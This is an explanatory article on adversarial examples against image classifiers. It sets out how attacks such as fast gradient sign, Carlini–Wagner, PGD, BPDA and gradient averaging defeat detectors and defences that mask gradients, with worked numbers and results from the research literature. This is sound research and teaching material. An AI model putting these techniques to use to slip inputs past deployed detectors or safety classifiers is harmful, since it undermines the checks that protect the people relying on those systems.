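# Why strong adversarial examples get past detectors, and why attacks on machine-learning defences have kept winning

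## Adversarial examples and what it means to detect one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is typically an image, and the altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but the model puts it in a different class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term after finding that hardly perceptible changes to the pixels could switch the answers of neural networks that did well on ordinary test images. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the underlying problem back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email would get it past a linear filter and still leave the message readable.

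A defender can try to label the altered input correctly, or can use a detector, a component that tries to notice the alteration and refuse to label the input. Most of the detectors that researchers have tested against attackers who knew about them have failed, partly because of how classifiers compute their answers.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The network passes this list through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a non-linear function, most often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them.

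A network's internal representation of an image at a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) is the list of values that the layer computes for that image. Researchers also call these values activations or features. Szegedy and colleagues compared single entries in this list with random combinations of entries. The images that gave a random combination its highest values had as much visibly in common as the images that gave a single entry its highest values. The meaningful information therefore seems to be in the list as a whole, which is one reason for a detector to read all of it.

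The last layer produces the logits, one score per class, which can be any size. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. People read them as probabilities, and the class with the largest one becomes the label. Suppose the logits for "panda", "gibbon" and "ostrich" are 5, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, and the label is "panda". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole chain as

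$$F = \mathrm{softmax} \circ F_n \circ F_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_1$$

where $F_1$ to $F_n$ are the layers and the output of $F_n$ is the vector of logits.

Three image collections recur throughout this literature. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, and an ordinary network classifies more than 99% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, and is much harder to classify. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

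### The gradient with respect to the input

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. This is the loss, written $J(\theta, x, y)$ for parameters $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$, and it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. During training, the developer works out how the loss changes with each parameter and shifts the parameters so as to lower it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and asks how the loss changes with each pixel:

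$$\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y) = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

This is the gradient with respect to the input. It has one entry for each of the $n$ pixel values, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by slightly brightening pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all $n$ entries in one backward pass through the layers, so the attacker needs little compute to get them.

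The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of its sign, a change that corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although it still looks like the same panda to a human.

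Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by considering a linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to the total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With an illustrative average weight of 0.1 and the 0.007 of the panda image, the total moves by about 2.15, which would cover most of the gap between "panda" and "gibbon" in the logits above. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for this calculation to be a fair guide.

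Random noise does much less damage, because its effects on the model's output mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, and the model still classified 51% correctly. Changes designed to cause errors, at roughly a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to zero. A model's accuracy on noisy images is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attacker who searches for its mistakes.

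### Distance, budget and target

"Slightly" needs a number, and two distances do most of the work. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered copy, then

$$\|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

The first, L2, is ordinary straight-line distance and combines all the changes. The second, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values changed. The two measures can rank the same alterations differently. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner point out that neither measure perfectly matches what a person would notice, and researchers use them mainly because they are easy to compute and everyone else reports them.

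The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the furthest the attacker may move an input from the original. For L-infinity attacks on images, it is often given as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of a normal image file. Limits also apply to other kinds of input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) mentions a spammer who can change only so many words before the message stops making sense. The paper's experiments raise the limit step by step to measure how quickly a classifier's performance drops. Other studies set no budget. They search for the adversarial example nearest to each image and report the average distance, which an effective defence should increase.

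Attacks also differ in what sort of mistake the attacker wants. The panda attack was untargeted: it raised the loss for "panda" and "gibbon" happened to come out. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label, and in one set of randomly picked photographs they got AlexNet, another ImageNet classifier, to label every altered image "ostrich". The gradient serves both purposes. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and moves the pixels so as to lower it. Targeted success is the more demanding standard, since anyone who can reach every wrong label can simply keep whichever lies closest. (Security papers sometimes use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or a particular set of inputs, a usage that Biggio and Roli keep.)

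### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

Nearly every detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The score $s(x)$ is meant to be high for adversarial inputs and low for natural ones, which are inputs that nobody has tampered with. The detector rejects $x$ if $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and otherwise accepts the classifier's label. The score can come from a second neural network trained to distinguish the two kinds of input, or it can be a statistic, such as the distance between the image's internal representation and those of training images with the same label.

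*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) treats a classifier and its detector as a single classifier that can also answer "reject". This combination is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered copy within the perturbation budget. An attacker therefore has to find a single altered copy that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores low enough to accept. Without the requirement that the original be labelled correctly, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust.

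The same worry applies to the figures by which people judge detectors. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects. The false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it rejects by mistake. Imagine a system that receives 1,000 natural images and 10 adversarial ones, with a detector that its owner can set at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Adversarial inputs rejected (of 10) | Natural inputs rejected (of 1,000) | Share of rejections that are adversarial |
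|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| Middle | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 6 | 10 | 38% |

These counts are invented, but the pattern is general. At the middle setting, the owner can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate even though more than nine in ten of the rejected images are legitimate. The low setting catches every attack but rejects almost a third of legitimate images. Only the high setting limits mistaken rejections to 1%, and it misses four attacks out of ten. Accuracy is no better as a summary, because a detector that never rejected anything would be right on 1,000 of the 1,010 images, or 99% of the time.

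A detector's true positive rate is meaningful only alongside its false positive rate at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ask researchers to report both. They want at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the full curve across thresholds. Even a 1% false positive rate could be too high for a system that handles millions of inputs a day and sees few attacks.

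### Three attackers

These rates also depend on the attacker. A detector that catches 95% of the adversarial examples in a test set, all made in one particular way, might catch a different share of another attacker's examples. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what she may change and what she wants to achieve. Carlini and Wagner hold the last two fairly constant and test each detector against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

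Their "zero-knowledge" attacker does not know there is a detector. She attacks the classifier alone, and the detector is then tested on the results. This is a static attack, meaning one designed without regard to the defence. It is the easiest of the three tests, so a detector that fails it will fail the other two as well.

The "perfect-knowledge" attacker knows the detector's design and all its parameters, so her attack is white-box. She can compute the gradients of both the detector's score and the classifier's loss, and search for an input that fools both. An adaptive attack is one built this way against a particular defence, after the defender has fully specified it.

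The "limited-knowledge" attacker falls between these two. She knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. She therefore trains her own detector on similar data, attacks it with full knowledge, and submits the resulting examples to the real system. This relies on adversarial examples transferring between models. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that an example made for one network will often fool another, even one trained on entirely different images. To imitate this attacker, Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half and gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. The test is informative only for a detector that resisted the first attacker but not the second, because it then shows whether keeping the parameters secret would have helped.

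Biggio and Roli defend giving the attacker perfect knowledge, which may seem unfair, as a way to measure the worst case. Secrecy is also a weaker protection than it seems, because an attacker may be able to train a substitute model. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for a black-box attacker, who learns about a system by sending it inputs and watching the answers. Despite the name, such an attacker may know that a detector is there.

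### The turn to detection

Around 2017, much research shifted from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting them, largely because attempts at correct classification had gone badly. Defensive distillation, a training method then among the most promising defences, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded against it every time. A year later they wrote that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training, has since had more success. Tramèr calls it the only empirical defence to have held up over time, but even in 2022 the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 without extra data misclassified about a fifth of the test images under attack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

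Detecting an adversarial example seemed easier than classifying it correctly. A detector only has to flag the altered picture as abnormal, without identifying the panda in it. Many researchers also expected adversarial examples to contain some trace, in the pixels or in the internal representations, that natural images lack. Seven papers proposed ten such detectors within about a year. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten, and Tramèr later proved that, given unlimited computing time, a detector that is robust to perturbations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations up to half that size.

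## What makes one attack stronger than another

How well a defence seems to hold up depends on the strength of the attack, and researchers call an attack strong for four different reasons. The attacker may have a larger perturbation budget or know more about the defence. She may have a better objective function, which is the quantity her search tries to raise or lower. Or she may optimise that quantity better, for instance by taking more steps or computing more useful gradients.

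A larger budget or more knowledge changes the threat model. If a defender claims 80% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and someone breaks the defence at 32/255, that doesn't disprove the claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defences are often easy to break outside their threat models, so they tested each defence within the limits its designers had set. A better objective or better optimisation leaves the threat model unchanged. Whether an adversarial example exists depends on the network, image and budget, and a better search makes the attacker more likely to find one that does.

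The strength of an attack affects how far to trust a robustness figure. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change to an image with 3,072 values, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Athalye and colleagues therefore object to capping the attacker's computing power. They argue that a model does not become more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

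### Two weak early attacks

The panda that became a gibbon came from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues write as

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The attacker computes one gradient and takes one step that uses the whole budget. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no other change within the budget does more damage, because the gradient has the same sign everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of those altered with a budget of 0.25.

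A deep network is only roughly linear, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one further away. Carlini and Wagner tested how much this limits the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, when the attacker wants a randomly chosen wrong label. Even when they allowed any step size, the method reached the chosen label for only 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. An attack that took many small steps of the same kind succeeded on 100% and 99%. Carlini and Wagner note that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the single-step method for speed, not to find the smallest change.

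The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), limits the number of pixels changed, known as the L0 distance, but not how much each one changes. For each pair of pixels, the attacker uses gradients to estimate how much a change would raise the target label's score and how much it would lower all the other scores combined. She picks the pair with the largest product of the two effects, sets both pixels to an extreme value, and repeats until the label changes or she reaches the pixel limit.

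According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), JSMA reached a 97% success rate while changing about 4% of the input values. But it never reconsiders a pixel it has already picked, so it changes more pixels than necessary. With random targets on CIFAR-10 it changed 58 pixels on average, while an attack by Carlini and Wagner changed only 13. JSMA is also slow on large images. An ImageNet photograph has so many pairs of values that each step would take about $2^{36}$ operations, so Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

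A defence that resists only these two attacks has therefore passed an easy test.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's own attack looks for the nearest image $x'$ to which the network gives a chosen wrong label $t$. The label itself is no help in the search, because it jumps from one class to another and has no gradient to follow. They replace it with a loss $\ell$ that falls steadily as the target label gains on its rivals, and they minimise

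$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The inner expression is the gap between the target's strongest rival and the target, and it turns negative once the target is ahead. The setting $\kappa$ (kappa) is the lead at which the loss stops falling, and the constant $c$ sets how much the loss counts against the distance.

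The first row below shows the logits from the earlier panda example, with "gibbon" now as the target. The other rows show logits the attacker might reach as she alters the image.

| Logits (panda, gibbon, ostrich) | Gap | Loss with κ = 0 | Loss with κ = 10 | Probability of "gibbon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.7% |
| 3, 3.5, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 61.1% |
| 1, 11, 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 99.99% |
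| 1, 13, 0 | −12 | 0 | −10 | above 99.99% |

With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the score for "gibbon" equals the highest other score. After that only the distance term matters, and reducing it moves the image back towards the original, so the search ends with an image that the network only just mislabels. With κ = 10, the loss keeps falling until the score for "gibbon" is 10 higher than any other, which produces a high-confidence adversarial example. This image is further from the original but more likely to fool a second network, so it is useful to an attacker who cannot see the parameters of the model under attack. Carlini and Wagner used such examples, made on an ordinary network, to fool a defended one.

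The whole procedure goes like this:

1. The attacker picks a target label and a starting value for $c$.
2. She writes each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$. Every image she tries is then a valid one.
3. She runs 10,000 steps of gradient descent with Adam, a standard optimiser.
4. If the network now gives the target label, she lowers $c$ so that distance counts for more. If it doesn't, she raises $c$. She does this 20 times as a binary search and keeps the nearest success.
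5. She rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels of an image file. If the rounding spoils the result, she repairs it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

The search for $c$ matters because $c$ can be too low or too high. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

Using logits instead of probabilities matters even more. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line between an original image and its adversarial copy, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first and then steep. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly a 500,000-fold difference. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end,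 when it makes the loss outweigh the distance term. Logits vary much less, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven objective functions, two of which apply the same formula, one to probabilities and the other to logits. With random targets on MNIST, the probability version succeeded 44% of the time and the logit version 100%. For the hardest target label, the figures were 18% and 100%. The network, the images and the attacker's knowledge were the same in both cases.

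The same flat stretch explains why defensive distillation had looked so good. The defender trains the network with its logits divided by a constant, typically 100, and removes the division afterwards. The network has learned to compensate, so its logits come out about 100 times larger than usual. The panda's would be 500, 200 and 0, which puts the probability of "gibbon" near $10^{-130}$. A 32-bit number cannot hold anything so small and rounds it to zero, and the gradient goes with it. The gap between the logits is 300, and its gradient is perfectly usable. (One puzzle remains. Dividing the logits by 100 again before the softmax should restore the lost gradients, but the fast gradient sign method still failed after this repair, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.)

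The same limits of computer arithmetic still cause zero gradients in some classifiers. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this problem in classifiers trained on voting data and overcame it by using a different loss function.

### Projected gradient descent

The other standard attack keeps the budget fixed and looks for the worst input within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the main tool for this. Each step is

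$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes some tens or hundreds of steps with a fresh gradient each time, and may repeat the whole run from other starting points. The fast gradient sign method amounts to a single large step from the original image.

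PGD searches for an adversarial example within a fixed budget, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the nearest one. Suppose that the nearest adversarial examples for four images lie at L-infinity distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can fool the network on two of the four, so robust accuracy is 50%. At 0.045 it is 25%. An attacker who finds the nearest adversarial example for every image can calculate robust accuracy at any budget, while PGD has to be run again for each budget. But defenders usually state their claims for one particular budget, and PGD tests such a claim directly.

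The two attacks also produce different images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network often mislabels the result with unusually high confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise can change the label back. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that natural images typically show neither trait. A detector can therefore catch the output of both attacks and still miss an adversarial example with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise.

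Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on the gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, which they called a universal "first-order adversary". They had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended in many different places, far apart, but the final losses were close together and had no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that rare, isolated inputs with a much higher loss could still exist. The conjecture also concerns the loss that PGD maximises, and a high loss helps the attacker only when it corresponds to a successful attack. Still, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

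### When the gradient is no use

All these attacks need a useful gradient. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Distillation did this by accident. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and they found three ways this happens. A defence may contain an operation whose derivative doesn't exist or is unreliable. It may behave randomly, so that each gradient reflects one random draw. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows uncontrollably.

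Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues (2018), is an example of an operation with no useful derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, and the number of ones rises with the value, like mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero except at the thresholds, where it is undefined.

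Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence to get its true output. When she works backwards to compute the gradient, she replaces the operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly, in this case a ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1. If the defence only cleans up the image and returns something close to the original, she can skip the cleaning step when working backwards. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still works. When Athalye and colleagues tried using the smooth function in both directions, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

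A thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy against Buckman and colleagues' own attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but 0% against BPDA. With adversarial training added, the claimed accuracy was 80%, and BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

Randomness calls for averaging. Cihang Xie and colleagues (2018) resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. In the technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws many sizes and positions, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

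$$g = \frac{\nabla_x J_1 + \nabla_x J_2 + \cdots + \nabla_x J_n}{n}$$

where $g$ is the direction she follows and $J_i$ is the loss under the $i$-th random choice of size and position. She has to know how the defence makes these choices but does not need to predict any particular one. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Averaging left 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

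When a defence involves a long chain of computation, Athalye and colleagues search over a different set of variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole chain.

Masking often gives itself away in a defender's own results. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the parameters does better than one with access.
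- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one still leaves some images correctly classified.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the original paper's white-box attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) used the last sign to test defences that compress an image before classifying it. All but one of the models failed under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget. Replacing the remaining model's gradient with random noise gave similar results, which suggests that the gradient had been of no use to the attacker.

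### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They took every paper that claimed robustness against white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof of it, which excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed security only against attackers without access to the model. Nine papers remained, including one that presented a method for recognising adversarial examples, which is not strictly a defence.

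| Defence | Images | Relied on masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | yes | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detection score) | CIFAR-10 | yes | 5% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | yes | 0% |
| Randomly switching off activations | CIFAR-10 | yes | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | yes | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | yes | 9% |
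| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a generated one) | MNIST | yes | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | no | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | no | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues counted six of those as completely broken, including the ones listed at 5% and 9% in the table, and Defense-GAN as partially broken. All the attacks stayed within the threat models that the original papers had set. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have failed on every image, but the real one makes mistakes when it generates the replacement image, and these mistakes disrupted the attack.

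The simplest method defeated the detection score. The attacker made high-confidence adversarial examples without taking the detector into account, and they still got past it.

The two methods based on adversarial training did about as well as their designers had claimed. The cascade version's 15% was weak for a budget of only 0.015, but it was close to the 16% reported in the original paper. Nine papers from a single conference are too few to show how often defences fail in general, but they do show that peer review was letting masked gradients through. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists masking as an open problem, with no single procedure that handles every kind of system.

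### When a higher loss means a weaker attack

Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attacker with perfect gradients and an ideal optimiser can still fail, because the input with the highest loss may not be a successful attack.

Cross-entropy, the loss usually used for both training and PGD, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. An image with a higher loss can still be labelled correctly while one with a lower loss is mislabelled. Suppose one altered panda image gets probabilities of 40% for "panda", 30% for "gibbon" and 30% for "ostrich". Its loss is 0.92, and the network still labels it correctly. Another gets 45%, 55% and 0%. Its loss is only 0.80, yet the network labels it a gibbon. With three classes, any loss above 1.10 guarantees a wrong label, because "panda"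 then has less than a third of the probability and another label must have more. The problem can matter when the attacker cannot push an image's loss that high.

Choosing a loss is harder when the defence includes a detector. Take a detector that rejects any image whose top logit leads by more than 8. An altered panda with logits of 3, 3.5 and 0 passes as a gibbon. If the attacker keeps raising the cross-entropy, the logits may reach 1, 11 and 0, and the detector rejects the image even though the loss is higher. The Carlini–Wagner loss with κ = 5 would have avoided this, because it does not reward a lead greater than 5. Real detectors compute more complicated scores, and finding one loss that covers both the classifier and the detector is a large part of attacking them together. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences and identified the consistency of the loss as an issue in five.

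### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen shows how much optimisation can matter on its own. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy the gradient. At each hidden layer, their network keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The version with the best reported results keeps a tenth of the values. Suppose a layer computes 3.00, 2.99 and 0.50, and $k$ is 1. The next layer receives 3.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two leading values, the next layer receives 0, 3.00 and 0, and every later layer may respond differently. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even very small changes to the input will probably alter which values are kept.

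They knew about BPDA and argued that it would fail here because the error of any smooth stand-in would build up from layer to layer. They also checked for one warning sign of masking and found that adversarial examples made on another network did less damage than white-box attacks, which seemed to rule masking out. In their table, their adversarially trained network kept 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (Tramèr and colleagues give the claim as 50.0%), compared with 43.6% for the same network with ordinary layers.

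Tramèr and colleagues began with plain PGD, using 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original tests. The loss jumped around, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the network's output changed as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The output stayed level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was accurate on each plateau but gave no information about the next one.

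So they averaged the gradient over a wider area. At each step they made 20,000 copies of the current image, added random noise to each with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255, and followed the mean of the gradients at those copies. The network itself is not random, so all the noise came from the attack. Averaging smoothed out the jumps and left the general slope. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen to 0.16% with adversarial training. Without it, accuracy had fallen to 0%, compared with the 13.1% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

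The budget, the attacker's knowledge of the network and the cross-entropy loss were all standard. Only the optimisation had improved, and it used about two million gradients per image. The earlier check against masking had failed because examples made for another network are a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

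Adversarial training had also lost nearly all its value, because it depends on strong adversarial examples and an attack that gets stuck on the plateaus produces weak ones. The defence had weakened the attack used in training, but it did not weaken the better methods that attackers could use later.

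## Whether an attack can always be strengthened until a defence fails

k-Winners-Take-All looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues found a better way to average its gradients. Cases like this suggest a general rule: any defence fails against a strong enough attack. Whether the rule is true depends first on whether "strong enough" allows a larger perturbation budget.

Let $f$ stand for the complete defence, including any detector. An attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if it finds an $x'$ for which

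$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x') \ne \text{reject}.$$

If $\epsilon$ has no limit, the rule is trivially true. The attacker can replace the panda with a genuine photograph of a gibbon. The classifier labels it "gibbon" and the detector accepts it, because nothing is wrong with it. Athalye and colleagues therefore expect any classifier to have 0% robust accuracy at an unlimited distance. A classifier that labels every image "truck" is an exception, since no change to a picture of a truck makes it wrong, but such a classifier is useless. A budget can also be too large by accident. One paper claimed its detector was robust at a budget greater than the distance between MNIST digits of different classes.

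With a fixed budget, the rule that an attack can always be strengthened until a defence fails is a substantive claim about the defence, and no theorem supports it. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as failure. For a system that checks faces at a border, one misread photograph may be a failure. Researchers usually call a defence broken when its robust accuracy falls to near zero, so a defence could misread that photograph and still pass their standard.

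The argument for the fixed-budget claim has four premises:

1. The defender settles on a defence, and the attacker moves afterwards.
2. The attacker can compute what the defence does, or can build a good enough imitation.
3. Some input within the budget is both mislabelled and accepted.
4. A search that the attacker can afford finds that input.

If all four hold for an image, the attack on that image succeeds. But each of them can fail.

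### Defenders who respond

A defender can retrain the model after an attack, but this only replaces one fixed target with another. The attacker can start again on the new model, losing only time and perhaps access, if the new version is harder to copy.

Some defences respond during an attack. They are aimed at an attacker who can only send images to a system and read the labels it returns. She can start with a photograph of a gibbon and move it step by step towards a photograph of a panda, keeping only changes that leave the label as "gibbon", until the image looks like the panda. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) say in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that such attacks can be as effective as white-box ones with enough queries.

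But the queries resemble one another, and a system that stores them can detect the pattern. Blacklight, a defence from 2022, stores a compact fingerprint of each query and looks for close matches among later ones. An attack called OARS then got past it by using each rejection to adjust its next queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, to train attacks that beat Blacklight without needing to learn from rejections. They also built a defence that withstood OARS. They conclude that a robust model needs defences of this kind as well, but that adaptive attackers will get past them unless the defences also adapt.

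So the attacker doesn't always move last against a live service. But limiting queries doesn't remove the model's adversarial examples. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or can train a good substitute, can search for them offline and send the system a single image.

### Secrets and random choices

An attacker with a good substitute model can also get around secret parameters. The defender can keep a better secret by making a new random choice for every image.

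Suppose a defender has three networks and picks one at random for each query. If one altered panda image fools all three, the random choice doesn't help. If every altered image within the budget fools at most two, the attacker succeeds at most two times in three, however well she searches. This is a modest gain in robustness. If she does succeed at that rate and can submit the image five times, with a new random choice each time, the chance that all five attempts fail is about 0.4%.

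Randomness often hides adversarial examples instead of removing them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that held up surprisingly well against PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning. The paper attributes this to gradient masking. Attacks that use no gradients could still work against a single such network, but choosing at random among several of these networks easily defeated those attacks too. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks, so a defender who relied on it could have reported a high robust accuracy in good faith.

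*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced it, argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They recognise exceptions that come with a proof of robustness, such as randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019).

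### When a proof rules out every attack

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the output on a given image. If the classifier labels that image correctly, no allowed change can produce an input that is both misclassified and accepted, even if the attacker knows every parameter and has unlimited computing power.

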